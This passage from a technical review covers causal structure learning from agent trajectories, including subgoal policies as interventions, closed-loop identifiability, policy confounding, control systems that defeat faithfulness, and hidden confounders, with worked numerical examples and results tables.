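| Method | Uses interventions? | Asia, 8 variables | Sachs, 11 variables | Chain, 13 variables | Densest graph, 13 variables |
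|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOTEARS | no | 14 | 22 | 39 | 71 |
| DAG-GNN, a neural-network relative of NOTEARS | no | 10 | 19 | 14 | 77 |
| Invariant causal prediction | yes | 5 | 17 | 2 | 16 |
| Its nonlinear version | yes | 8 | 17 | 12 | 28 |
| A Bayesian method by Eaton and Murphy | yes | 0 | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory |
| Ke and colleagues | yes | 0 | 6 | 0 | 7 |

Seven errors on the densest graph is also a good result, since that graph has 78 arrows. But the comparison with NOTEARS and DAG-GNN is weak evidence of the algorithms' merits, because neither can use interventional data, and basic NOTEARS assumes linear equations while these variables are categories. Both did worse on the 13-variable chain than a learner that drew no arrows, which would make 12 errors. Invariant causal prediction, which looks for causes whose relation to their effect stays the same across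 datasets, is a fairer comparison, and it came within two errors on the chain.

The learner identified the target of the intervention 95% of the time with three variables, 93% with four, 85% with five and 71% with eight. Guessing at random among eight would be right 12.5% of the time. With seven variables, the learner trained almost as well with its own guesses as with the true targets. When it guessed at random or made no guess, it learned much more slowly or not at all.

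Ke and colleagues also tried removing each penalty on 18 graphs of three to eight variables. Removing the penalty on arrows did not reduce final accuracy, probably because the interventions themselves reveal false arrows. Removing the cycle penalty caused errors on six of the 18 graphs, including six wrong arrows on the densest eight-variable graph.

The method needs a lot of data. Typical settings involve at least 50,000 interventions, and drawing fresh samples throughout would require more than a billion observations of each kind, so the researchers capped the number of samples per intervention.

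### What the scoring phase lacks in passive data

The scoring phase checks whether mechanisms fitted in one situation still hold in another. Passive recordings contain only one situation, so the check only measures the same fit again.

For example, let A be a fair coin, and let B copy A 90% of the time. The table gives the geometric mean probability that the learner's model assigns to the value of the supposed effect, with and without the arrow under test.

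| Arrow under test | Passive data, with / without arrow | After an intervention on the supposed cause, with / without arrow |
|---|---|---|
| A → B (real) | 0.72 / 0.50 | 0.72 / 0.50 |
| B → A (false) | 0.72 / 0.50 | 0.30 / 0.50 |

In passive data, the two arrows fit equally well. Bengio and colleagues prove that for two variables with any number of values, whichever direction the model assumes, its best fit assigns each pair of values exactly the frequency with which the pair occurred. The probabilities of both arrows rise until the cycle penalty forces a choice between them, and the data can't determine which is right. If someone sets B by a coin flip, B no longer carries information about A. The model with the false arrow still predicts A from B with confidence, is wrong half the time, and does worse than a model with no arrow.

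In trajectories, time order rules out backward arrows, so passive data can still help identify the graph. A real arrow from one step to the next usually improves prediction, so the update raises its probability. If an arrow makes no difference, the likelihoods with and without it are equal, the gradient is zero on average, and only the penalty on arrows can remove it. When two inputs move together, as the brake and the wipers do on rainy days, nothing in the training signal favours the brake. An adapted version of the method classified only 52% of arrows correctly on Zhu and colleagues' offline data, which suggests that even the usable signal may be hard to extract in practice.

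### Subgoal policies in place of interventions

An agent that can still act can create the variety missing from its data. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2022) proposed one such method, CDHRL, in *Causality-driven Hierarchical Structure Discovery for Reinforcement Learning*. The agent learns small policies that each raise or lower one variable, and uses them as interventions.

The agent begins with only one variable it can set, its own action. It then repeats a cycle:

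1. It picks a variable it can control, draws a target value at random, uses its policies to bring the variable to that value, and records what follows until the variable changes again.
2. It runs a version of Ke and colleagues' method on the recordings, allowing arrows only from one step to the next, and keeps those with a probability above 0.8.
3. If all the causes of some new variable are now under its control, it trains policies to raise and lower that variable too. Those policies can call on the policies for the causes.

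In one of Peng and colleagues' examples, an agent that can already make a stone pickaxe discovers that having one affects its chances of getting iron ore. It learns to collect iron ore, and can then find out what iron ore is useful for. The cycle ends when the agent finds no new arrows to add to the graph.

They tested CDHRL in two games. 2D-Minecraft is a simplified Minecraft on a 10 × 10 grid, with 21 kinds of object and a reward only for getting a diamond. In Eden, the agent sees an 8 × 8 window of a 40 × 40 grid. It has to find food and water and survive the night, and its only reward signal is a penalty for dying. The baselines were four hierarchical methods, in which one policy sets goals for another. HAC and LESSON discover useful goals from their own exploration, and MEGA practises goals in an order that depends on its training progress. OHRL received a list of goals after the researchers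 had removed the useless and unreachable ones.

CDHRL learned faster than all four in both games and ended with the best performance. In 2D-Minecraft, the success rates of HAC, LESSON and OHRL stayed near zero for the first million steps because those agents rarely reached a diamond to learn from. OHRL's failure is the most informative because it had a good list of goals but no information about which goals depend on others.

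Peng and colleagues also got a more accurate graph from the interventions than from random actions, using the same discovery method. The gap was especially wide on the structural intervention distance, which counts the pairs of variables for which a graph leads to a wrong prediction about an intervention. This is the best evidence here that purposeful behaviour can help discovery, although the paper shows these results only as curves. The final graph still had mistakes. Sometimes it linked sticks directly to iron ore and left out the stone pickaxe in between, which did little harm, since an agent that gets sticks first is still making progress towards iron ore. Leaving 10% of the useful variables out of the data did not seriously hurt performance either.

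### Choosing which subgoal to try next

CDHRL uses the graph to decide which subgoals are reachable, but explores among them at random. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions*, choose the next intervention by its likely value for the final goal. One of their rules uses the learned causal model to estimate how much achieving each subgoal would raise the chance of reaching the final goal, and picks the subgoal with the largest estimated increase. Another looks for the easiest route through the graph from the subgoals already reachable to the final goal.

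They also prove that when n subgoals form a tree in which each has b children, the training required grows at least as fast as n²b with random choice, but no faster than b log²(n) with targeted choice. For sparse random graphs the bound is weaker, and the advantage of targeted choice shrinks as arrows become more common. The theorem assumes that the discovery step makes no mistakes.

Khorasani and colleagues replaced the discovery step as well. They assume that each subgoal needs either all of its direct causes (a pickaxe needs wood and stone) or any one of them. For each subgoal, they fit a weighted sum of the other subgoals, with a penalty on non-zero weights, and predict that the agent will achieve the subgoal when the sum is above zero. Under their assumptions, the positive weights in the best solution mark the direct causes. In 2D-Minecraft, their method had a structural Hamming distance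 of 12.3, against 19.8 for Ke and colleagues' method. False arrows fell from 15.6 to 6.3, but missing arrows rose from 4.2 to 6.0.

The time each method took to succeed in half its attempts at 2D-Minecraft shows which of the two changes mattered more:

| Method | Minutes to 50% success |
|---|---|
| New discovery step, targeted choice | 33.7 |
| New discovery step, random choice | 38.1 |
| OHRL | 133.8 |
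| HAC | 185.5 |
| HER (learns from failed attempts by relabelling their goals) | 249.1 |
| CDHRL | 352.3 |

Targeting saved only about four minutes. The much larger gap to CDHRL must come from the new discovery step and other differences between the two programs. CDHRL is also slower here than OHRL and HAC, although it beat both in Peng and colleagues' tests. Those tests counted steps in the game, whereas minutes also include the computing time for repeated rounds of causal discovery.

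### Is a subgoal policy a clean intervention?

Khorasani and colleagues think following the policy is equivalent to do(X = 1), with a probability of at least 1 − ε, if the policy reaches its subgoal with at least that probability and a subgoal stays achieved once the agent has reached it.

A policy brings about X = 1 through the arrows into X, whereas the operation do(X = 1) deletes those arrows. To get a pickaxe, an agent has to gather wood and stone and walk to a workshop, so by the time it has the pickaxe, its location and the other items in its bag have changed too. The policy replaces only the equation for the agent's action, so it intervenes directly on the action and indirectly on the pickaxe.

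Collecting data with the agent's policy does no harm if the learner records the whole state and holds the other variables fixed when testing each one. The policy does not change the environment's rules, and it takes the agent to situations that random play seldom reaches. Problems arise when the recorded state is incomplete. In 2D-Minecraft, Peng and colleagues' causal graph includes the contents of the backpack and the action, but not the positions of materials on the map.

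Suppose half the maps are rich in materials, and the policy gets a pickaxe on 90% of rich maps and 10% of poor ones. That makes 50% overall, the success threshold in Khorasani and colleagues' experiments. Suppose the agent later finds some other item on 50% of rich maps and 10% of poor ones, whether or not it has the pickaxe. Among runs where the agent got the pickaxe, 90% were on rich maps, so it finds the item in 46% of them. In the other runs, it finds the item in 14%. Intervening on the pickaxe would give 30% either way. The learner wrongly draws an arrow from the pickaxe to the item because success at the subgoal was a sign of a rich map. A policy that always succeeded would not cause this error, so it matters how small ε is.

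The condition that a subgoal stays achieved also excludes many ordinary goals, such as collecting meat in Eden, where the agent eats what it collects. Peng and colleagues' procedure avoids this assumption by stopping the recording when the variable changes, but its recordings are short for anything the agent soon uses up.

Some arrows cannot be found even if every policy works perfectly. Suppose a torch needs both wood and a stick, and a stick needs wood. If subgoals stay achieved, the agent never has a stick without wood, so it cannot observe whether a stick alone would be enough to make a torch, and the arrow from wood to torch remains hidden. Khorasani and colleagues prove that their data identify the graph only up to such undiscoverable causes. Deleting the wood while keeping the stick would settle the question, but the agent can only take actions that the game allows.

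## How the agent's own policy distorts the evidence

An agent's policy determines which combinations of values its records contain. For example, an agent that never holds a stick without wood cannot learn what a stick does alone. The same limit applies whenever a competent agent pursues its own goals. This probably explains why FOCUS and competing methods all failed on the single-policy car recordings, and it is why CDL trains a separate policy to collect its data.

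The policy distorts the evidence in three ways. It can make the action depend so closely on the state that nobody can separate their effects. It can make one state variable a proxy for another through the actions that led to the current state. And an agent that is good at holding a variable steady removes the correlations that would show what affects it.

### Steering that never wavers

Suppose the driver steers by exactly a(t) = −x(t). The car's equation becomes

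x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) − 0.5x(t) + u(t) = 0.4x(t) + u(t)

A learner that fits x(t+1) = θ_x x(t) + θ_a a(t) + noise can establish only that θ_x − θ_a = 0.4. These three pairs of coefficients fit every recording equally well:

| θ_x | θ_a | Arrows into the next distance | Expected next distance from x = 1 if the driver lets go of the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | from distance and steering | 0.9 |
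| 0.4 | 0 | from distance only | 0.4 |
| 0 | −0.4 | from steering only | 0 |

More recordings of the same driver do not break the tie, and the usual penalties break it in favour of a wrong model. A penalty on the number of arrows favours the two graphs with one arrow, both of which are wrong. A penalty on squared weights selects θ_x = 0.2 and θ_a = −0.2, a model in which turning the wheel left moves the car right.

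Control engineers call this the problem of identifying a system "in closed loop", meaning while a controller is running it. The recorded states and inputs can be put in a table with one row per variable and one column per time step. For linear systems without noise, *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (2023) shows that the data fit only one system if and only if no row is a weighted sum of the others. Here the condition fails, because the steering row is the distance row multiplied by −1. *Data-Driven Output Feedback based Analysis and Control for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear System* (2026) covers a similar case, in which the input copies one of the state variables and the data leave the system undetermined. Outside knowledge can supply the missing information. If the car's maker states that the steering coefficient is 0.5, the distance coefficient has to be 0.4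 + 0.5 = 0.9.

The recordings do determine the 0.4, which is enough to predict this driver but not to evaluate a different one. A driver who steers by −kx(t) multiplies the distance by 0.4 + (1 − k)θ_a at each step. Since θ_a could be any number, for every k except 1 some model that fits the data predicts that the car will leave the road. *Experiment design using prior knowledge on controllability and stabilizability* (2025) uses the principle that a control rule is safe if it stabilises every system consistent with the data. By that standard, the recordings support only the rule the driver already used, k = 1.

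Mao and He (2023), in *Unidentifiability of System Dynamics*, extend the condition to nonlinear models. For each parameter, they list how much each observation would change if the parameter changed slightly. Under a technical condition, a parameter is unidentifiable exactly when its list is a weighted sum of the lists for the other parameters. In the lane example, the lists for θ_x and θ_a are x(t) and −x(t), so neither parameter is identifiable. Mao and He design controllers that make parameters unidentifiable, so that an eavesdropper who records a system's inputs and outputs cannot learn enough to attack it. An agent could also produce uninformative records on purpose, although ordinary skill is a more common cause.

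### How much unsteadiness is enough

Now let the driver waver, so that a(t) = −x(t) + e(t), where e(t) has standard deviation σ_e. Substituting this into the fitted equation gives

x(t+1) = (θ_x − θ_a) x(t) + θ_a e(t) + u(t)

The wavering e(t) is the only part of the steering that the distance does not predict, so all the information about θ_a comes from how the next distance varies with it. The standard error of a regression slope is the standard deviation of the noise, divided by the standard deviation of the input and by the square root of the number of observations. For n transitions this is

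SE = σ_u / (σ_e √n)

For the effect to stand z standard errors from zero, θ_a / SE must equal z, and solving for n gives

n = z² σ_u² / (θ_a² σ_e²)

The table uses θ_a = 0.5, σ_u = 1 and z = 4. With z = 4, the effect is four standard errors from zero, and a test at the 5% level detects it about 98% of the time. The last column assumes ten transitions a second.

| Standard deviation of the wavering | Transitions needed | Driving time |
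|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 6 seconds |
| 0.1 | 6,400 | 11 minutes |
| 0.01 | 640,000 | 18 hours |

Accurate prediction takes much less data than accurate estimates of the separate coefficients. With 6,400 transitions and a wavering of 0.1, the standard errors of θ_x and θ_a are both about 0.125, but the standard error of their difference is about 0.011. The model then predicts this driver's next position almost as well as possible, while its estimate of the wheel's effect is still rough. A good score on further recordings of the same driver is therefore no evidence that the graph is right.

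The formula assumes that the wavering is unrelated to the other influences on the car. If the driver twitches the wheel in response to unrecorded gusts, this hidden information makes the estimate approach a wrong value as n grows.

### Representations that hold under only one policy

A policy can also make state variables correlate with one another, because earlier actions partly determine the present state. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits* (2023). In their example, a robot either fetches coffee or makes copies. It always takes the direct corridor to the coffee machine, so it enters the printer room only when someone has asked for copies. When the corridor is blocked and the robot has to go through the printer room to get coffee, it returns with copies instead, because until then being in that room had always coincided with a request for copies.

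Their definitions concern state representations, where a representation Φ is a choice of which variables to keep. Φ is Markov if any two states with the same kept values lead, after the same action, to the same reward and the same probabilities for the next kept values. It is π-Markov if this holds for the states that policy π visits and the actions that π takes there. A representation can thus be adequate for one policy and inadequate for the environment. Suau and colleagues say that π confounds Φ if, for some state and action,

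R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same mismatch appears in the probabilities of the next kept values. The left side is the reward in the states that the policy actually visits. The right side considers every state that shares the kept values, visited or not. They prove that if a π-Markov representation gets by with only some of the variables in a minimal Markov one, the policy confounds it.

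### The Frozen T-Maze

In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, but it can remember it. It always sees its own location. It has to travel to the far end, where there is a green goal and a purple goal. The reward is +1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal, −1 for reaching the other goal, and −0.1 for each step.

While the agent moves at random, its location gives no information about the signal, so predicting the reward at a goal requires both variables, and the pair (signal, location) is a minimal Markov representation. Once the agent learns the shortest routes, it goes up at the first step if the signal was green and down if it was purple. After that step its location identifies the signal, so location alone is π-Markov and the agent can forget the colour. Under this policy the reward at the green goal is always +1, but under do(location =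 green goal) it is +1 or −1 depending on the signal, which the representation no longer contains.

Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a standard algorithm that learns only from its current policy's experience. They tested the agents in the same maze with a patch of ice that pushes an agent from the upper path to the lower one, or the reverse. The ice changed only the route, since an agent could reach all the same positions in the original maze. At first the average return rose in both mazes. Once the agents had committed to their routes, it fell in the icy maze and stayed high in the original. The paper plots the fall but gives no number for it. The rewards indicate its scale, because an agent that slides across and then relies on its location ends up at the wrong goal and receives −1 instead of +1.

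To check the explanation, they switched the remembered signal from green to purple at various points in training and measured how much the agent's choices changed. After 10,000 steps, the signal strongly affected its choices in the top right corner, just before the goal. By 100,000 steps, it affected them only at the starting cell.

These experiments tested agents, not causal discovery algorithms, but the results apply directly to discovery. In the trained agent's recordings, location determines the signal, so a conditional independence test would show that the signal adds nothing once location is known, and the algorithm would delete a real arrow from signal to reward. A learner may also add false arrows. In another example, a fixed start and a fixed route make the step counter a perfect proxy for location, so a learner that looks for the smallest set of predictors may choose the step counter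 instead. Recording every variable does not prevent the problem. In a third maze, called Diversion, the agent sees its exact row and column, but its best route never leaves the top row, so it learns to ignore the row and gets lost when a diversion sends it to the bottom one.

Suau and colleagues built these mazes to expose the effect, and they leave open how common it is elsewhere. They cite earlier reports of video-game agents that relied on the timer or on background clouds, both of which change as the agent progresses through the game. In the lever-and-light simulation described earlier, Caron and colleagues found that planning with a learned model can make the problem worse. Their planning agent learned the false link from light to reward in both its policy and its reward model. The model then produced imaginary trajectories containing the error, and the policy trained on them.

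### Control that cancels correlation

A thermostat or a cruise control exists to hold one quantity steady. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, studies what such devices do to the data. In his simplest example there are four variables: the quantity under control P, its target R, the controller's output O, and the disturbance D, which stands for every other influence on P. For a cruise control, P is the car's speed, O is the engine's contribution, and D is the effect of wind and hills. The equations are

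dO/dt = k(R − P)

P = O + D

This is an integrating controller, one that keeps raising its output for as long as P is below target. It senses P and never senses D. Kennaway set R to 0 and k to 100, so the controller needs about 0.01 seconds to settle, and let D drift at random over about a second with a standard deviation of 1. A simulated run of 1,000 seconds gave these correlations:

| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
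|---|---|---|
| Output O and controlled quantity P | yes, both ways | 0.002 |
| Disturbance D and controlled quantity P | yes | 0.043 |
| Output O and disturbance D | no | −0.999 |

A learner working from this table would link the output to the disturbance and leave the controlled quantity unconnected.

All three correlations follow from the algebra. With R = 0, P is −1/k times the rate at which O changes. The average of O times its rate of change is the total change in ½O² divided by the length of the run, which goes to zero on a long run if O stays within bounds, so O and P are uncorrelated. Since D = P − O, the covariance of P and D then equals the variance of P, and their correlation is the standard deviation of P divided by that of D. In this run the standard deviation of D was 23.2 times that of P, and 1/23.2 = 0.043. The variance of D is the sum of the variances of P and O, so the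 correlation between O and D is −√(1 − 0.043²) = −0.999. The better the controller, the closer the three correlations come to 0, 0 and −1.

In one of Kennaway's variations, the target R also moves at random. The output's correlations with P, R and D are then all about 0.72 in magnitude, but its correlation with the error R − P, its only direct cause, is −0.002. In another, an observer can record only 90% of the disturbance's variance. P is the sum of the output and the whole disturbance, but the sum of the output and the recorded part correlates with P at only 0.132. The unrecorded part has a standard deviation of 0.318, compared with 0.046 for P.

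### The argument against faithfulness

Learners rely on faithfulness whenever they delete an arrow because a test found independence. Kennaway's case against it has five steps:

1. The standard defence of faithfulness is that two influences would cancel exactly only by a coincidence of probability zero.
2. A controller works by making its output offset the disturbance, so cancellation is its function.
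3. The controlled quantity therefore has almost no correlation with the things that drive it, while the output and the disturbance, which have no direct link, correlate almost perfectly.
4. This pattern survives changes in the parameters, and longer runs do not remove it.
5. Control systems are everywhere in living things, machines and societies.

He concludes that no method that requires faithfulness applies to such systems, and that no extension along the same lines can rescue it.

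The third and fourth steps need a qualification, because the correlation between D and P is not exactly zero. The equations fix it at 0.043, and Kennaway reports that it barely changes from run to run. He treats correlations below 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero, because two unrelated drifting series of this length often reach that size by chance. But the link violates faithfulness only approximately, and enough data would reveal it. The amount needed depends on the controller's skill. With widely spaced, independent samples, a correlation of 0.043 takes about 8,600 observations to reach four standard errors, and a controller ten times as good would require a hundred times as many.

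For agents, the second step is the strongest. The cancellation in the earlier example, where a driver steers by −1.8x(t), need not be a coincidence. The variance of the next distance contains the term (0.9 − 0.5k)² Var(x), where k is how hard the driver steers, and k = 1.8 minimises it. A driver who practised staying in the middle of the lane would therefore end up steering this way. Skilled agents have, in effect, chosen their parameters, which violates the probability-zero defence's assumption that nobody chose them.

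### Replies that use passive data

One reply is to sample faster, and Kennaway partly agrees. He simulates a capacitor, whose current is proportional to the rate of change of its voltage. Closely spaced samples reveal this link, whereas samples taken further apart than the time over which the voltage stays correlated with itself do not. But he also points out that an integrating controller's output stays uncorrelated with P no matter how fast the disturbance changes.

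That is true of correlations at a single moment, but transitions give learners more information. In his simulation, each step lasts 0.001 seconds and changes the output by −0.1P. Once a test holds the present output fixed, the present P determines the next output exactly, so the arrow from P to O is easy to find. The arrow from O to P remains hidden for the same reason as with the unwavering driver, because the recorded values completely determine the output, leaving it no variation of its own. Fast sampling can therefore show how an agent reacts without showing what its actions do. It needs no experiment, but the recording must be that fast and precise enough to detect the small errors that a good controller leaves.

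Another response is to assume a weaker condition. In 2008 Jiji Zhang and Peter Spirtes proposed triangle faithfulness, under which a learner can check much of the rest of faithfulness from the data. Kennaway tested this condition on his moving-target example, where it requires twelve correlations to be non-zero, and found that six were zero. He adds that the data from each example are faithful to some graph, but not the true one, so no check on the data alone can detect the problem.

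For trajectories, causal minimality is a more useful weakening of faithfulness, because the one-step test behind CDL needs only minimality and full coverage. Kennaway's controller satisfies minimality, since its output affects P, but its data lack full coverage, and no assumption can make up for that.

Changes in the agent's goal can sometimes reveal how its output affects P. In the example with a moving target, the target R affects P only through the output O and is unrelated to the disturbance. Dividing the covariance of R and P by the covariance of R and O therefore gives the effect of the output on P. Kennaway's table implies a value of about 0.98, and the true value is 1. This method requires a record of the target, which is a dial setting for a cruise control but is usually internal for an animal or a trained neural network.

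### Replies that need an experiment

Random actions give the output some variation that is independent of the disturbance, and the sample-size formula then gives the amount of data the learner needs. Someone has to add this randomness unless the agent's actions already vary for reasons unrelated to the disturbance, and the randomness makes control worse.

The other experimental approach is to disturb the system deliberately. Kennaway describes the Test for the Controlled Variable, a procedure by the psychologist William Powers. The experimenter picks a quantity that the agent may be controlling and pushes on it in a way that should move it. If it hardly moves, something must be opposing the push, and whatever else changed at the same time may be the agent's output. In this test, the absence of an effect is evidence of a causal link. The push has to be gentle and slow enough for the agent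 to counteract, because a push that overwhelms the agent shows only how the system behaves when control has failed.

The results of such an experiment can mislead an investigator who doesn't consider that a controller may be present. In Kennaway's example, someone places a candle beside a thermostat. The thermostat stays at its set temperature, the furnace works less, and the rest of the room gets colder. An investigator who had not noticed the thermostat might look for a sensor that lets the furnace detect candles.

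### Records from more than one policy

Suppose one driver steers by −x(t) and another by −0.5x(t), and neither ever wavers. The first driver's recordings give θ_x − θ_a = 0.4, and the second's give θ_x − 0.5θ_a = 0.65. Solving the two equations together gives the true values, θ_a = 0.5 and θ_x = 0.9, which neither driver's recordings could supply alone. About 360 transitions from each driver are enough to put the estimate of θ_a four standard errors from zero, compared with 6,400 from one driver who wavers by 0.1. If the second driver instead steers by −0.9x(t), each has to supply about 10,500, because more similar policies give less information about θ_a. The method assumes that only the driver changed. If the gentler driver also had a heavier car, the two equations would have different unknowns.

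Engineers have used this idea for half a century. Ljung, Gustavsson and Söderström (1974), in *Identification of linear, multivariable systems operating under linear feedback control*, analysed controllers that alternate between several linear rules. Their later survey, *Identification of processes in closed loop*, showed that ordinary prediction-error methods give correct estimates in a number of feedback cases. It also found that feedback does not necessarily make estimates less accurate, and that the most informative inputs may even require it. Feedback is thus harmful mainly when nothing else moves the input. *Informativity Conditions for Multiple Signals* (2025) examines more generally when several records, each too uniform alone, can together replace one varied record.

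Two policies can help even when nobody recorded the actions. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2025), in *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets*, consider videos of two agents in the same environment. The parts of the scene that the agents control should behave differently in the two sets of videos, and the parts that they don't control should behave the same. In the simplest case, an action leads to one of two outcomes, and the agents choose the first with frequencies γ_A and γ_B. A classifier trained to tell whose video an image came from will then learn to separate the two outcomes. The number of observations it needs grows as

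1 / ((γ_A − γ_B)² ε²)

where ε is the acceptable error rate. This is the inverse-square law of the wavering driver again, with the difference between agents in place of the unsteadiness of one.

Long trajectories are harder because early misclassifications corrupt the later steps. CRAFT, an algorithm by Levine and colleagues, limits this by training a separate model for each pair of successive steps. Each model estimates from the two images how likely each agent was to have produced them, and the algorithm then groups the pairs with similar scores. The researchers prove that a polynomial amount of data is enough, but the bound grows as 1/α⁴, where α measures how much the agents' relative preferences differ at every state.

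They tested CRAFT on a simulated task with 30 steps, in which each observation had 128 binary components in scrambled order. The agent's action set one component, and the rest mixed its value with background processes. One agent acted at random, and the other kept the current value three quarters of the time. The table shows how often each method's chosen component matched the one that the agent controlled:

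| Method | 500 trajectories per agent | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 86.4% | 97.7% | over 99.9% |
| Classify the agent from single observations | 67.8% | 68.7% | 69.7% |
| Classify the agent from successive pairs | 87.4% | 86.1% | 82.1% |

The pairwise classifier did slightly better than CRAFT with little data but got worse with more, probably because the researchers had included decoy components that become more attractive as the data grow. The task is artificial, and the theory assumes that the agents respond only to what they control, which isn't true of a driver who slows down for rain.

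Suau and colleagues' experiments on policy confounding support the same conclusion. DQN, which learns from a store of past transitions, maintained its best performance in all three of their mazes and in the altered versions. Its store of 100,000 transitions included many from earlier, less skilled policies. When the store held only the latest 10,000, DQN's performance in the icy maze fell, because recent policies are similar to one another.

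In the appendix to their work on CBM, Wang and colleagues advise collecting offline data with a diverse set of policies. If the only data come from one policy, they suggest adding data from agents that are learning several different tasks, since agents with different rewards, and at different stages of training, behave differently. They did not test this advice separately. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of varied data more directly, and found that a small share of varied recordings rescued FOCUS on the single-policy car data.

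### Randomness that someone wrote down

If the driver is a computer program, it can add a random number e(t) to its steering and log it. A learner can then regress the next distance on e(t) alone, and the slope is 0.5. With a wavering of 0.1, this takes about 7,600 transitions, compared with 6,400 when the learner also adjusts for the distance, because the distance now counts as noise. But the estimate stays correct even if the program also responds to unrecorded factors, because e(t) has no causes in common with the car's movement.

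Logging the random variation in an agent's actions matters as much as having it. If the variation isn't logged, the learner can use it only by knowing everything the agent was responding to and subtracting its influence. The best recent evidence on randomness in general is Ghosh and colleagues' 2026 study of several agents, in which the learned graph improved steadily as the share of random actions rose.

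### Exploration and its limits

An agent still in training can explore to reduce this distortion. In the Frozen T-Maze, DQN coped with the ice even with the small replay buffer when Suau and colleagues kept 10% of its choices random instead of phasing randomness out. PPO also kept its performance on the ice when a random action replaced its own 20% of the time. The same noise did not help PPO in Key2Door, where the agent must collect a key near the start of a corridor and open a door at the far end.

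A follow-up paper suggests why. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) calculates how often an agent that reaches the last cell of a similar corridor has the key. Even when the agent moves left or right with equal probability, it has the key 83.2% of the time. When it makes the best move 90% of the time, the figure is 99.9%. In a corridor with two moves, replacing a fifth of the agent's actions with random ones makes only about one move in ten wrong. Random noise added to single steps seldom produces a long detour, so the agent almost never reaches the door without the key, which is the situation that would teach it to check for the key.

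When an experimenter chooses the inputs, control theory has a standard for whether they vary enough. An input sequence is persistently exciting of order k if no fixed weighted sum of k successive inputs is zero throughout the recording. For a controllable linear system without noise, excitation of high enough order guarantees that the data determine the system, a result known as Willems' fundamental lemma. *Experiment design using prior knowledge on controllability and stabilizability* seeks inputs that guarantee this for every system consistent with the experimenter's prior knowledge, whatever the starting state.

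This result depends on the system having no noise. In the noisy lane, steering by exactly −x(t) passes the excitation test, because random bumps keep moving the car and the steering follows them. Yet the data still cannot distinguish coefficients of 0.9 and 0.5 from 0.4 and 0. A learner should therefore check how much the actions vary when the state is the same, not overall.

Exploring through random actions may be unacceptable in safety-critical work, and Suau and colleagues note that enough noise can change which policy is best. For example, an agent walking along a cliff edge should keep further from it if it sometimes moves at random.

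### Giving rare transitions more weight

Suau proposes a remedy that costs no extra randomness. Many algorithms update a policy using the Q-value, the total reward that the agent can expect after taking a given action in a given state. Others use the advantage, which subtracts the average value of the situation as the agent represents it. Suau proves that if the representation is Φ, the advantage of a state and action equals

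(1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − average Q of the other pairs that share Φ(s))

The first factor shrinks the update for common pairs and leaves it large for rare ones.

In Key2Door, moving right at the door has a Q-value of 1 if the agent has the key and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent's representation contains only its location and it moves at random, the advantages are 0.305 with the key and −0.695 without it. Once it makes the best move 90% of the time, they are 0.006 and −0.994. A routine success then hardly changes the policy, while a rare failure changes it a lot.

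In all three mazes, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the original and the altered versions, while agents trained on Q-values did badly in the altered ones. This seems to contradict the earlier paper, in which PPO failed although it uses advantages by default. Suau suspected that PPO failed there because of a common step that rescales the advantages within each batch, which removes the effect of the first factor. When he compared agents with and without the rescaling, those with it failed again. Larger batches helped agents trained on Q-values in two mazes but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze. He draws no conclusion about larger problems and does not guarantee that the resulting representations are causal.

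The method applies to an agent that is still generating data. With a fixed set of recordings, a researcher could use the same idea by giving more weight to the few runs in which the agent reached the door without the key. This reweighting is impossible if the agent always had the key.

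## Hidden information behind the recorded actions

Policy confounding can mislead a learner even when the recordings contain every variable. A different problem arises when the agent reacts to something missing from the recordings.

Suppose the driver feels each gust of wind through the wheel and steers against it, and nobody records the wind. The gust is the noise u(t) in the car's equation, so the driver's rule becomes

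a(t) = −x(t) − 0.5u(t) + e(t)

Let the gust u have variance 1 and e variance 0.25. At a fixed distance, steering varies as −0.5u(t) + e(t), which has variance 0.5 and covariance −0.5 with the gust. Regressing the next distance on distance and steering therefore gives an estimated steering effect of 0.5 − 0.5/0.5 = −0.5. The true effect is 0.5, so the learned model gets the direction of the effect wrong. If e has variance 0.75 instead, the estimate is exactly 0, and a method that uses independence tests removes the arrow from steering to the next distance.

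### When a logged action counts as an intervention

A learner may treat a logged action as an intervention if the record contains everything that affects both the agent's choice and the outcome. Bareinboim and colleagues call this condition "no unmeasured confounder". It requires the recorded history to include every modelled variable that the agent's rule responds to, and anything else that affects the agent's choice to be independent of the noise in all the other equations. A driver may therefore act on unrecorded whims, like e(t), but not on unrecorded knowledge of the wind. When the condition holds, the probability of an outcome given the history and the action is the same whether the agent chose the action or an experimenter imposed it.

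Andersen and Zhao (2025) write in *A Graphical Approach to State Variable Selection in Off-policy Learning* that much of the reinforcement learning literature implicitly assumes the agent has no private information. The assumption comes from games and simulators, where it is usually true. In CartPole, a standard test in which an agent balances a pole on a cart, the state is four numbers, and an agent that sees only those numbers has no private information. The assumption may not hold for records of people at work. In Andersen and Zhao's main example, a shipping company's staff set container prices partly on word-of-mouth reports of competitors' prices, and competitors' prices also affect how many containers customers book.

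Causal discovery researchers also disagree about whether to allow for hidden causes of actions. Briglia and colleagues could treat actions as interventions because their agents acted at random, but *CausalPlan* assumes no hidden causes even though its agents follow their own policy. Bareinboim and colleagues, and da Costa Cunha and colleagues, instead allow hidden inputs in the equation for the action.

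Andersen and Zhao simulated the shipping company to see what the assumption costs. A standard algorithm learned a new pricing policy from 100,000 simulated histories of 500 weeks each, and they compared its revenue with that of the staff who had set the recorded prices:

| Hidden information about competitors | Staff's revenue | Learned policy's revenue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,969 | 2,056 | +4.4% |
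| Weak | 2,390 | 2,621 | +9.7% |
| Medium | 3,002 | 2,934 | −2.3% |
| Strong | 3,221 | 3,112 | −3.4% |

The staff's revenue rises with the quality of their tips, which the learned policy does not have as an input. The decline in the last column therefore comes partly from this missing information and partly from a biased estimate of the effect of prices.

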